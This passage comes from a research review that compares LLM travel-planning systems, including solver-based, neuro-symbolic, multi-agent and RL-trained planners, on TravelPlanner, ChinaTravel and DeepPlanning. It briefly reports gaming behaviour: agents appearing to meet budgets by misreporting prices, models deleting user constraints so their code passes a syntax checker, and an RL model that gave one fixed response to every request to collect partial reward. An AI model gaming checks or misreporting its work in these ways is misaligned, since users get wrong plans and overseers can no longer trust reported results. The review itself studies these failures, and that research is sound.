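Here *f<sub>i</sub>* is the group's fare for journey *i*, *n* the number of travellers, *q<sub>j</sub>* the price per person of meal *j*, *r<sub>i</sub>* the number of rooms, *p*(*a<sub>i</sub>*) the price per room per night, and *B* the budget.

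In the example plan, the group spends one night in Minneapolis and three in St. Cloud, so *t*<sub>1</sub> = 1. A Minneapolis lodging with a two-night minimum would break the second constraint. The solver could change the lodging or move the journey to a later day. Either choice would also change the total cost, and the solver accounts for all these effects together.

The solver also cannot select a restaurant that is not in the search results, because it chooses restaurants by their position in the results and a constraint keeps each position within the list. A language model could still miscopy a name in the last step.

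Z3 is sound, so any plan it finds satisfies the encoded constraints. It is also complete, so it will find a plan if one exists, given enough time. Hao and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per request.

### Repairing an impossible request

When the constraints conflict, Z3 returns an unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that cannot all hold at once. In one example, the core contained the constraint that the first journey needs a valid flight. The language model looked up flights from St. Petersburg to Rockford, found none and suggested another destination. If the user accepts a suggestion, the model edits the code and runs the solver again. If the user rejects it, they can explain why, and the model suggests something else.

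Hao and colleagues tested this process with simulated users, some of whom refused to change one requirement, such as the budget. The tests used 39 international holiday requests and 12 altered TravelPlanner requests. Averaged over the types of user, the system found a feasible version of 81.6% of the holiday requests and 91.7% of the TravelPlanner requests within 20 rounds. For the holiday requests, the success rate was lowest with users who refused to change their budget, at 61.5%.

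Without the solver, the success rate was about 25% on both sets. However, that version made only one list of suggestions, so the gap reflects both the solver and the additional attempts. The explanation of the conflict mattered less. On the holiday requests, the system succeeded 63.7% of the time within ten rounds without it, compared with 78.6% for the full system.

### Few bad plans, but some missing ones

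The generated code gathered its own information from TravelPlanner's database. In the main comparison, Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, had the highest test score at 93.9%, and GPT-4 scored 90.2%. OpenAI's o1-preview passed only 10.0% of the validation requests when it wrote the plans itself from supplied information.

| Base model | Test requests with a plan | Final pass rate, test | Final pass rate, validation | Validation, with extra translation step |
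|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.4% | 93.9% | 93.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4 | 91.5% | 90.2% | 93.3% | 98.9% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 67.8% | 66.7% | 84.4% |

When GPT-4 first summarised each request in a fixed set of fields, it passed 97.0% of the test requests. Hao and colleagues left this extra step out of their main comparison because the field descriptions give the model additional information about the task.

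With a solver, at least 97% of the test plans each model delivered were valid. When Mistral Large failed, it usually produced no plan, which is easier for a traveller to notice than a wrong plan. GPT-4 without a solver delivered a plan for every request, but about 96% of those plans were wrong.

### Combining program code with a language model

*TriFlow* (Chen, Suleiman and Chen, 2026) uses code to build the outline of a trip and a language model to fill it in. The system first retrieves flights, hotels and other options, and checks them for consistency. It then sets the order of the cities and the days in each, and adds transport, lodging and meals. Later steps may not violate a constraint that an earlier step has satisfied. Finally, the model proposes improvements for up to eight rounds, and the system accepts a change only if the plan remains feasible.

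TriFlow, using GPT-4o, gathered its own information and passed 91.1% of TravelPlanner's validation requests. It took 22.6 seconds per request, compared with about four minutes for Hao and colleagues' system. TriFlow scored 97.7% with GPT-4o-mini on *TripTailor* (2025), a benchmark created partly because TravelPlanner relies on simulated data. Chen, Suleiman and Chen describe TriFlow's checks on time, place, budget and preferences, but they do not list the rules in the code or test the system with parts removed.

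Some of TriFlow's detailed scores are hard to reconcile with TravelPlanner's rules. On medium requests, 5% of its plans failed "Within Sandbox", but all its plans passed the budget test. Under the automatic-failure rule, at most 95% could have passed the budget test.

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, divide travel planning by subject. A language model extracts the constraints and sorts them into local and global ones. Four behaviour trees, which are branching control procedures, then plan transport, lodging, meals and attractions in parallel. At each branch, the model receives only the constraints relevant to it. A coordination mechanism checks the combined plan against the global constraints, mainly the budget. If the combination fails, the system records it to avoid repeating it, and the trees generate alternatives.

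With DeepSeek-V3, Behavior Forest passed 91.7% of the validation requests when it gathered its own information and 94.4% when the information was supplied. The first score fell to 75.6% without coordination, and to 34.4% when the much smaller Mistral-7B replaced DeepSeek-V3, so the control structure does not make up for a weak model. Yuan and colleagues do not say exactly which benchmark rules are written in code.

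They also ran Hao and colleagues' solver system with DeepSeek-V3. It delivered a plan for 90% of requests and a valid plan for 85%, so about 5% of requests received a flawed plan and 10% received none. Behavior Forest delivered a plan for every request, but about 8% of its plans were flawed. Which system is better depends on how much harm a flawed plan does.

Every plan the solver system delivered met all the commonsense constraints, so the flawed plans must have broken a user requirement. The commonsense rules are the same for every trip and appear in the worked examples, but the model has to translate each user's requirements from scratch.

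### HiMAP-Travel: three rules in code

HiMAP-Travel, whose coordinator and day-planning agents appear above, puts far fewer rules in code. Its base model, Qwen3-8B, gathers its own information after training on TravelPlanner's 45 training requests. A shared program enforces the budget, the ban on repeated venues and consistent means of transport. When an agent tries to add a restaurant, the program locks the shared record, checks the choice and either saves it or returns an error. The model must learn the other rules, such as those on routes, cuisines and minimum stays, from rewards in training.

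Even a ban on repeated venues requires some judgement, because the same place can appear under slightly different names. Bui and colleagues therefore treat two names as the same venue if they are similar enough. A loose similarity threshold wrongly blocked eight valid bookings, while requiring an exact match let through 12 duplicates.

The checks did not remove every violation they covered. In one analysis, the rate of budget overruns was 4.1%, compared with 12.5% for a comparable sequential agent. Some overruns may remain because the system returns its best attempt after three unsuccessful rounds of bargaining, even if that attempt breaks a rule.

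When users revealed their requirements over several messages, HiMAP-Travel passed 44.3% of two-turn tests and 37.4% of three-turn tests, four to six percentage points more than ATLAS in each case. If a new requirement made an earlier day's plan unworkable, HiMAP-Travel could return to a saved state and plan again. The two systems also used different models, one small and trained for the task, the other large and not trained for it.

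The table below shows the differences in what each system encodes.

| System | Base model | Information | Rules in code | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues' solver | Claude 3 Opus | Gathered by generated code | Nearly all benchmark rules, taught through examples | 93.9%, test |
| TriFlow | GPT-4o | Gathered by the system | Time, place, budget and preference checks; no full list | 91.1%, validation |
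| Behavior Forest | DeepSeek-V3 | Gathered, or supplied | Mainly budget coordination; no full list | 91.7%, or 94.4%, validation |
| HiMAP-Travel | Qwen3-8B, trained | Gathered by the agents | Budget, repeated venues, transport mode | 52.7%, test |

### Search guided by a programmed evaluator

A program can also guide the search without anyone translating the request into formulas. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (2025) describes Mind Evolution, in which a language model writes many candidate plans and a program scores them. The model then combines and refines candidates over several generations, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). Because a program scores the plans, they have to be easy to check.

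Mind Evolution solved over 95% of TravelPlanner requests. Using Gemini 1.5 Pro on the requests that a faster model had left unsolved raised the rate to 100% on the validation set and 99.9% on the test set. Success rates for a single attempt and for the best of many separate attempts declined on longer trips. The decline was less clear for Mind Evolution and for another method that revised its plans repeatedly.

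The guiding program applies the benchmark's constraints, as LLM-Modulo's critics do. LLM-Modulo passed only 20.6% of the validation requests with GPT-4-Turbo, though Hao and colleagues cite 65% for a version with o1-preview. To score well, a system evidently needs a way to find a plan that satisfies the scoring rules as well as access to them.

### The dispute over prior knowledge of the rules

TravelPlanner's developers object to methods that use the benchmark's rules. The *TravelPlanner Leaderboard* allows developers to use evaluation feedback on the training set. For the validation and test sets, it prohibits handwritten hints about common sense, on the grounds that they don't generalise beyond the benchmark. It also prohibits converting test requests into structured formats for optimisation. Hao and colleagues' worked examples state several commonsense rules, including the ban on repeated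 restaurants, so they seem to be the kind of hint the developers meant.

Cheng and colleagues write that solver-based methods soon solved the TravelPlanner benchmark. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ChinaTravel* that tests with templated requests and a fixed list of constraints are nearly saturated and no longer show where such systems fail.

Hao and colleagues reply that most successful planning methods need some preparation for the task, and that users never see this work. They also tested their method on four new problems, such as assigning tasks to robots, giving it one travel example and a few lines describing each new problem. With GPT-4o, the method found the best solution in 72% to 100% of 25 scenarios, depending on the problem, while a tool-using agent did so in 0% to 4%. This shows that the method can transfer to new problems, although the descriptions contained some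 of the rules the code had to enforce.

In practice, a travel company already knows many of the rules a plan must obey, because its records contain minimum stays, opening hours and seat numbers. It has no reason to make a language model guess these rules, although it cannot know in advance everything a customer might ask for. Bui and colleagues point out that their check-and-save procedure resembles existing booking systems, in which hotels often hold a room before the guest confirms.

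### ChinaTravel: open-ended requests

Shao and colleagues' benchmark, ChinaTravel, helps separate these two kinds of knowledge. Its database covers ten Chinese cities, and 25 fixed rules determine whether a plan is feasible. Users can also set requirements that don't come from a fixed list, such as a limit on restaurant spending alone or arrival in Shanghai before 6 p.m. on the second day. The benchmark includes 154 requests written by people for validation and another 1,000 for testing.

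The evaluation expresses such requirements in a small programming language. For a dining budget of 1,000 yuan, the code adds up the cost of every meal and checks that the total does not exceed 1,000. Combining a few basic operations this way can express requirements the developers did not foresee.

Shao and colleagues' own planner is neuro-symbolic, meaning it combines a language model with formal search. The model translates the request into this language, and a syntax checker returns errors for up to five rounds. A search program then has five minutes per request to build the itinerary. It adds one activity at a time, using the model's recommendations, and backtracks when a constraint fails. The table gives the final pass rates with DeepSeek-V3.

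| Method | Easy synthetic requests | 154 human requests | 1,000 human requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct with one example | 5% | 2.6% | – |
| LLM-Modulo with a perfect checker | 4.3% | 2.6% | – |
| Neuro-symbolic planner | 52.6% | 37.0% | 23.3% |
| Neuro-symbolic planner, perfect translation | 74.0% | 45.4% | 31.6% |

The neuro-symbolic planner did far better than the pure language-model agent, but it scored well below the 90% or more that solver systems achieve on TravelPlanner. LLM-Modulo did no better than ReAct on the human requests, even though its checker included all the rules.

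ReAct's results also show why checking only the user's requirements can mislead. With GPT-4o, ReAct appeared to meet all the stated requirements for 46.8% of the 154 human requests, but none of its plans satisfied all the feasibility rules. Shao and colleagues suspect it took shortcuts. For example, an agent can appear to keep to a budget by misreporting a price.

They identify translation as the main bottleneck, but their results suggest that search was a larger obstacle on human requests. Perfect translation would have fixed 45% of the failures on the easy requests, but only 13% on the 154 human requests and 11% on the 1,000. Even with perfect translation, the program delivered no plan for 41.6% of the 154. Better translation might help more if the search were stronger, because the program can run out of time even with a correct list of constraints.

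Results from Behavior Forest support this explanation. Yuan and colleagues report that it reached a pass rate of 68.8% on ChinaTravel's human requests with the same base model, well above what Shao and colleagues' planner achieved with perfect translation. When they ran that planner themselves without perfect translation, it reached 41.6%, so differences in setup explain only a small part of the gap.

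Even a solver that is guaranteed to find a plan if one exists may not find it in the time allowed. Shao and colleagues also tested TTG, a system that turns the request into linear equations and inequalities. With *N* places and *T* time slots, the number of constraints grows roughly in proportion to *N*<sup>3</sup>*T*. A two-day trip with only 22 places and one-hour slots had about 600,000 constraints. Within 15 minutes, TTG found solutions for 23% of two-day trips and 6% of three-day trips.

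ChinaTravel supports the objection as a criticism of TravelPlanner scores, which give little evidence of how a system handles requirements its developers did not anticipate. It also supports the practical reply that when a service knows the rules, enforcing them in code gives a large advantage, even if customers' requests are open-ended.

### Mistranslated constraints, missing constraints and false data

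A sound solver guarantees that a plan satisfies the constraints and data the solver was given, but these may differ from what the traveller needs. If the request was translated into constraints that are too strict, the solver may find no plan, and someone can investigate. Constraints that are too loose are harder to notice, because the solver returns a plan that looks correct but may not meet the traveller's needs.

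Some requirements are hard to translate into formal constraints because users state them indirectly. "Local cuisine" means different food in Shanghai and Beijing, and a family whose children can't eat spicy food should probably avoid Sichuan restaurants. *TripScore* (2025) also describes solvers as good with rigid rules but poor with vague intentions. When Shao and colleagues removed the names of places and categories from the formal constraints and asked models to fill them in, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were each right more than 90% of the time on TravelPlanner. On the indirect references in ChinaTravel, GPT-4o was right only 53% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 76%.

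Feedback on the code can make the translation worse. In ChinaTravel, several models responded to syntax errors by deleting constraints. The code then passed the checker but no longer contained everything the user had asked for. After the same process, GPT-4o's translations had about two fewer constraints on average than DeepSeek-V3's.

People make translation errors too. One of the handwritten examples in Hao and colleagues' prompt is for a trip on 3–7 March, but its instructions are to search for flights on 16–18 March. A solver given those instructions would work correctly but use flights for the wrong dates.

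A constraint may also be missing because nobody thought to include it. The Minnesota plan contains only real places and stays within the budget, but few travellers would accept it. On the last day, the group has breakfast and lunch in St. Cloud and then takes a taxi to Atlanta. The ride lasts 17 hours and 19 minutes, so they would arrive during the night or early the next morning. The plan's three taxi rides cost $3,845, nearly half the budget.

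The systems of Hao and colleagues and of Yuan and colleagues also cannot detect false data, as both groups acknowledge. Zhao and colleagues note that translator systems often rely on static or incomplete data. A budget constraint can make the effect of wrong prices worse. Suppose that two hotels both charge $150 a night, the traveller can afford $120, and the database mistakenly lists one at $100. The solver will reject the hotel with the correct price and choose the one with the wrong price. If a language model extracts prices from web pages, as in the live-search experiment with ATLAS, it may hallucinate the wrong price, and the solver will use it as if it were correct.

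## Comparisons across base models: how far reasoning ability limits the gains

A solver takes over the search for a valid plan, whereas ATLAS uses a language model to gather the information, list the constraints, and draft and check the plan. Choi and colleagues conclude that ATLAS, once it is given the benchmark's unusual rules, performs as well as its base model's capabilities allow. If they are right, a stronger model should raise the scores, and better searches or clearer rules should add little.

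### ATLAS with two base models

Choi and colleagues ran ATLAS and the simpler ReAct agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025. The table gives percentages of plans.

| Requests | Measure | Gemini, ReAct | Gemini, ATLAS | Claude, ReAct | Claude, ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Final pass rate | 20.6 | 44.4 | 11.7 | 23.3 |
| | All commonsense constraints met | 29.6 | 48.3 | 22.8 | 37.8 |
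| | All hard constraints met | 46.6 | 74.4 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| Test | Final pass rate | 19.5 | 35.0 | 10.4 | 18.0 |
| | All commonsense constraints met | 26.0 | 40.5 | 16.5 | 31.0 |
| | All hard constraints met | 47.8 | 70.6 | 39.1 | 42.0 |

ATLAS roughly doubled the final pass rate on the validation requests with both Gemini and Claude. Claude with ATLAS did about as well as Gemini with ReAct, so the choice of model mattered about as much as using ATLAS.

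With Gemini, ATLAS greatly improved compliance with both commonsense and hard constraints. With Claude, it improved commonsense compliance by a similar amount but barely changed hard-constraint compliance. Claude may have listed the user's requirements badly, overlooked violations or failed to repair them. The results don't show which role limited Claude's gains, because each version used one model for all five roles and Choi and colleagues removed components only from the Gemini version. Replacing Claude with Gemini in one role at a time would show this.

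### Two rules that ATLAS had not been told

ATLAS's most common remaining errors were repeated restaurants and trips that mixed flights with driving. Many real travellers do these things, so Choi and colleagues added rules against them to the constraint manager's instructions and ran ATLAS again.

| Base model | Rules supplied | All commonsense constraints met | All hard constraints met | Final pass rate |
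|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 48.3 | 74.4 | 44.4 |
| | Yes | 70.6 | 71.1 | 59.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | 37.8 | 38.9 | 23.3 |
| | Yes | 48.3 | 47.2 | 33.3 |

The rules helped both models, but the gap between them grew from 21 to 26 percentage points. Not knowing these two rules therefore does not explain why Claude did worse.

Both types of error largely disappeared. Choi and colleagues report that the remaining errors were mainly illogical city routes and hallucinated details, which they attribute to the base model's limited reasoning. But their breakdown covers only commonsense errors. With Gemini, 73 of the 180 plans still failed, and 20 of those met every commonsense constraint but broke a hard one, such as the budget. With Claude, the same was true of 27 of the 120 failed plans.

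It is also debatable whether a hallucinated detail is a reasoning error. Agents often invent items because they never searched for the real ones, and a missing transport search can produce an odd route. Choi and colleagues did not check how many of the remaining errors came from missing searches.

### Longer trips and extra requirements

The next table gives the final pass rate by trip length, with 60 validation requests per column.

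| Base model | Method | 3 days, one city | 5 days, two cities | 7 days, three cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ReAct | 45.0 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| | ATLAS | 75.0 | 31.7 | 26.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ReAct | 28.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| | ATLAS | 46.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 |

(Gemini's ReAct scores average 22.8% here, compared with 20.6% in the main results.)

More days mean more chances to fail, but that explains only part of the drop. If ATLAS with Gemini made independent errors at the same daily rate on every trip, its 75% success rate on 3-day trips would imply

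$$0.75^{5/3} \approx 0.62 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.75^{7/3} \approx 0.51$$

for 5-day and 7-day trips. The actual rates were about half as high. Moving from five to seven days cost only three more plans, so the main difficulty seems to come with the second city. The agent then has to choose cities, divide the nights between them and connect them.

Most of the decline was in commonsense compliance. The share of Gemini's ATLAS plans that met every commonsense constraint fell from 83.3% on 3-day trips to 33.3% on 5-day trips, while the share that met every hard constraint fell from 86.7% to 70.0%. Poor reasoning about routes could explain this, but longer trips also need more searches and have more meals and journeys, which makes the two unusual rules easier to break. Repeating the rule test for each trip length would show how much of the decline remains once the agent knows the rules.

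Extra user requirements had a less consistent effect, as ATLAS did best on hard requests with Gemini but on easy requests with Claude. With Gemini, it produced passing plans for 43.3% of easy requests (one hard constraint), 35.0% of medium requests (two) and 55.0% of hard requests (four). With Claude, the rates were 30.0%, 18.3% and 21.7%.

Hard requests had the highest commonsense compliance with both models. One possible reason is that only hard requests can exclude a means of transport, which can make a commonsense rule easier to follow. If a traveller refuses to fly, for example, the plan can't mix flights with driving, which was one of ATLAS's most common errors.

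### The same model with and without extended reasoning

Comparing Gemini with Claude doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues tested several models with extended reasoning on and off, using the travel tasks in DeepPlanning, which require minute-by-minute itineraries. The table shows the percentage of fully correct plans. The Qwen 3.5 Plus scores come from the March 2026 leaderboard.

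| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.4 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.8 | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3 | 25.0 |

GPT-5.2's jump looks like a new ability, but a general reduction in errors could produce it. Reasoning raised its commonsense score from 54.3 to 88.5 and the share of plans that met every personal requirement from 29.9% to 83.3%. Suppose that a plan passes each of the eight commonsense groups at the average rate, and that all failures are independent. The expected shares of fully correct plans are then

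$$0.543^8 \times 0.299 \approx 0.2\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.885^8 \times 0.833 \approx 31\%$$

which are close to the observed 0.4% and 35.0%.

Qwen 3.5 Plus is an exception. Its commonsense score fell from 83.6 to 76.8 with reasoning on, and even without extended reasoning it produced more correct plans than Claude Opus 4.5 did with extended reasoning. Other differences between models, such as their training, can evidently matter as much as the reasoning setting.

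Travel scores also rose quickly between models, from a best of 35.0% in January 2026 to 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 on Zhang and colleagues' leaderboard in March. The travel tasks did not change in that time. The leaderboard has no scores for later models such as GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so it cannot show the current limit.

Some models released after March still did badly on a different test. *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark for geographic agents published in November, includes multi-day itineraries whose places must fit together. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash produced correct itineraries in 8.7% of cases, Grok 4.5 in 6.0%, and the other six models in at most 2.0%.

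### More reasoning or more searching

A model that reasons more might also look up more facts. Across the models in DeepPlanning, scores generally rose with the number of tool calls. GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting made about 224 calls per travel task, roughly three times as many as Claude Opus 4.5. It scored 12.7% higher than GPT-5.1 but took nearly ten times as many turns, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from better planning and how much from more searching.

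Claude Opus 4.5 provides a clearer comparison because its score rose with reasoning on, even though it averaged fewer tool calls (72.9, down from 79.5) and fewer turns (12.5, down from 16.9). More searching therefore cannot explain the gain, although better-chosen searches might.

A model can also score higher by exploring more possible plans. *HyperMCTS* (2026) uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many partial solutions and concentrates on the promising ones. Qwen3.6-27B produced fully correct travel plans for 10.4% of DeepPlanning tasks with a plain ReAct agent and 33.8% with HyperMCTS, which is close to GPT-5.2's score. A base model's score with a simple agent can therefore understate what it can achieve.

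The base model affected results even when the search method stayed the same. Averaged over travel and shopping, HyperMCTS solved 47.3% of tasks with Qwen3.6-27B and 36.9% with the earlier Qwen3.5-27B.

### Reinforcement learning on travel plans

Training can raise a model's score without making the model larger. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Planner-R1*, trained two Qwen3 models to plan trips with TravelPlanner's tools. They took 180 requests from the benchmark's combined training and validation sets, had the model attempt each one eight times, and reinforced the better attempts. The reward for a plan was

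$$r = r_{\text{format}}\left(\lambda_1 m_{\text{cs}} + \lambda_2 m_{\text{hard}} + \lambda_3 M_{\text{cs}} + \lambda_4 M_{\text{hard}} + \lambda_5 F\right)$$

Here *r*<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the plan has the required format and 0 otherwise. The terms *m*<sub>cs</sub> and *m*<sub>hard</sub> are the shares of commonsense and hard constraints that the plan meets. Each of *M*<sub>cs</sub> and *M*<sub>hard</sub> is 1 if the plan meets all constraints of its type, and *F* is 1 if the plan meets all constraints of both types. The weights *λ* determine how much partial credit a plan earns.

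Suppose a plan for an easy request repeats a restaurant but is otherwise valid. With every weight set to 1, it scores 7/8 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2.875, compared with 5 for a fully valid plan. If only *λ*<sub>5</sub> is above zero, it scores 0, the same as a plan with many invented hotels.

The training compares each attempt with the average of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

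When all eight attempts at a request earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. Qwen3-32B initially passed 0.6% of requests, so eight independent attempts would all fail about 95% of the time (0.994<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.95). It still reached 44.3% when trained with rewards only for fully valid plans. The smaller Qwen3-8B, which started at zero, scored zero in all five runs with that reward and needed partial credit to learn.

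The table gives percentages for the 1,000 test requests. The trained models' scores are averages over five runs of 500 training steps. Training used a partial-credit reward throughout for the 8B model, but switched from partial credit to the stricter reward for the 32B model.

| Model | All commonsense constraints met | All hard constraints met | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 23.4 | 71.1 | 21.2 |
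| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 1.7 | 7.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 78.5 | 55.1 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 69.0 | 46.2 | 39.9 |

Longer training raised the best average scores to 56.9% for the 32B model and 56.4% for the 8B model, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The trained models did much better than GPT-5 on the commonsense rules and worse on the user's own requirements. Example plans had likewise taught Xie and colleagues' GPT-4o mainly these fixed rules, whereas nobody had told GPT-5 that a restaurant must not appear twice. GPT-5 did make some real planning errors, such as failing to return home or inventing a hotel. But its low score also reflects unfamiliar rules, so losing to an 8B model doesn't mean GPT-5 reasons less well.

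Other results also suggest that the models mostly learned this particular task. Zhu and colleagues turned off Qwen3's extended reasoning because it had not helped in early trials. Training for 2,000 steps raised the 32B model's score from 11.3% to 19.5% on trip-planning questions from another benchmark and from 28.0% to 33.9% on a customer-service test. These gains are useful but far smaller than those on TravelPlanner.

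The remaining errors differed with model size. The trained 8B model still struggled most with hallucinated details and costs. The 32B model invented fewer items but often chose unsuitable lodgings, such as ones with a minimum stay longer than the visit. It also exceeded budgets.

Rewards can also mislead researchers about what a model has learned. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that in early experiments on TravelPlanner, the reward rose steadily while the model learned to give the same response to every request. That response met enough basic constraints to earn partial credit. A fixed response could not satisfy more than half of 1,000 different requests, so this problem cannot explain Zhu and colleagues' final pass rates. Models can exploit rewards from a language-model judge in a similar way, so *TripScore* uses fixed rules to score plans during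 training.

Training may also reduce the need for an elaborate system. Bui and colleagues' multi-agent system, HiMAP-Travel, scored 52.7%. Zhu and colleagues scored slightly higher with a single 8B agent that used the same base model. However, they trained it on four times as many requests, so the two results do not show which design is better.

### Changing the system and the model separately

In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested improving the system around a model and training the model itself, separately and together, on DeepPlanning's travel tasks with two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. A separate language model repeatedly proposed changes to each model's system, such as new prompts and tools. The researchers kept the changes that helped on 48 development tasks, then trained each model on its best runs with the improved system.

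The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, on 72 tasks that neither process had used.

| Base model | Original system | Improved system | Original system, trained model | Improved system, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.164 | 0.297 | 0.290 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.323 | 0.442 | 0.454 | 0.449 |

The two improvements had additive effects on the 4B model, but either one alone gave the 9B model almost the full gain. The runs used for training came from the improved system, so the 9B model had apparently learned to do by itself what the system had previously made it do.

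With the 4B model, system changes reduced endless loops and raised the share of development tasks that received a plan from 59% to 88%, but they did not reduce the share of runs that ended in a poor plan without any obvious fault in the process. Training the 9B model cut such failures on the unseen tasks from 28% of runs to 5%. This supports the idea that some errors come from the model, but also shows that training can remove most of them.

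The benefit of system changes also depends on whether the model can use them. Three models whose plans initially scored only 0.13 to 0.17 showed no measurable gain. Kimi K3, a much more capable model, still gained about 0.05, mostly because its plans improved.

### Separating reasoning from its rivals

The LLM-Modulo experiments are some of the best evidence that the base model limits results. Final pass rates ranged from 5.0% with GPT-3.5-Turbo to a reported 65% with o1-preview. The models differed in how well they could use the travel data and the critics' objections to produce a valid plan. Missing data or lenient checking doesn't explain the gap, because the models had all the travel data and the critics enforced the benchmark's own rules. Systems that use a solver produce passing plans for over 90% of requests with models no newer than these, so the limit applies to agents that rely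 on the model to search for a valid plan.

Missing information remains a possible cause in agents that look things up themselves. ATLAS's score stopped rising after five further searches, but a checker that wrongly accepts a plan also ends the search. Tian and colleagues found that training cannot always make up for information the model does not receive. On web-navigation tasks, much of their system's improvement came from showing the model its last two pages instead of one. Training the model on successful runs from that system brought no measurable gain, whether it saw one page or two.

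Limits on tool calls are less likely to explain most of the failures. ATLAS could make up to 120 calls, and the reference plan for a 7-day TravelPlanner trip needs 17 searches, though a run with many more searches could still reach the limit. DeepPlanning allowed 400 calls, well above GPT-5.2's average of 224, but the hardest tasks may have needed more than the average.

A clearer test would give several base models the same requests and vary two things: whether the model searches for itself or receives a complete set of records, and whether it is told all the benchmark's rules or has to infer them. A program would check every plan, and all models would have the same limits on tokens and rounds of revision. If the models still differed when they had all the records and rules, missing records and unstated rules could not explain the difference. Running one model at several reasoning settings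 on the same saved search results would separate the effect of reasoning from that of searching.

The same experiment could include versions with and without a constraint manager, a comparison Choi and colleagues made only on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A stronger model may need the manager less for the user's stated requirements. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 without a constraint manager met every hard constraint in 71.1% of its plans, about the same as the 70.6% for ATLAS with Gemini on the same test requests. It met every commonsense constraint in only 23.4%, compared with 40.5% for ATLAS. The two agents had somewhat different tools and prompts, but the figures suggest that a constraint list would help GPT-5 most if it covered rules the user had not stated.
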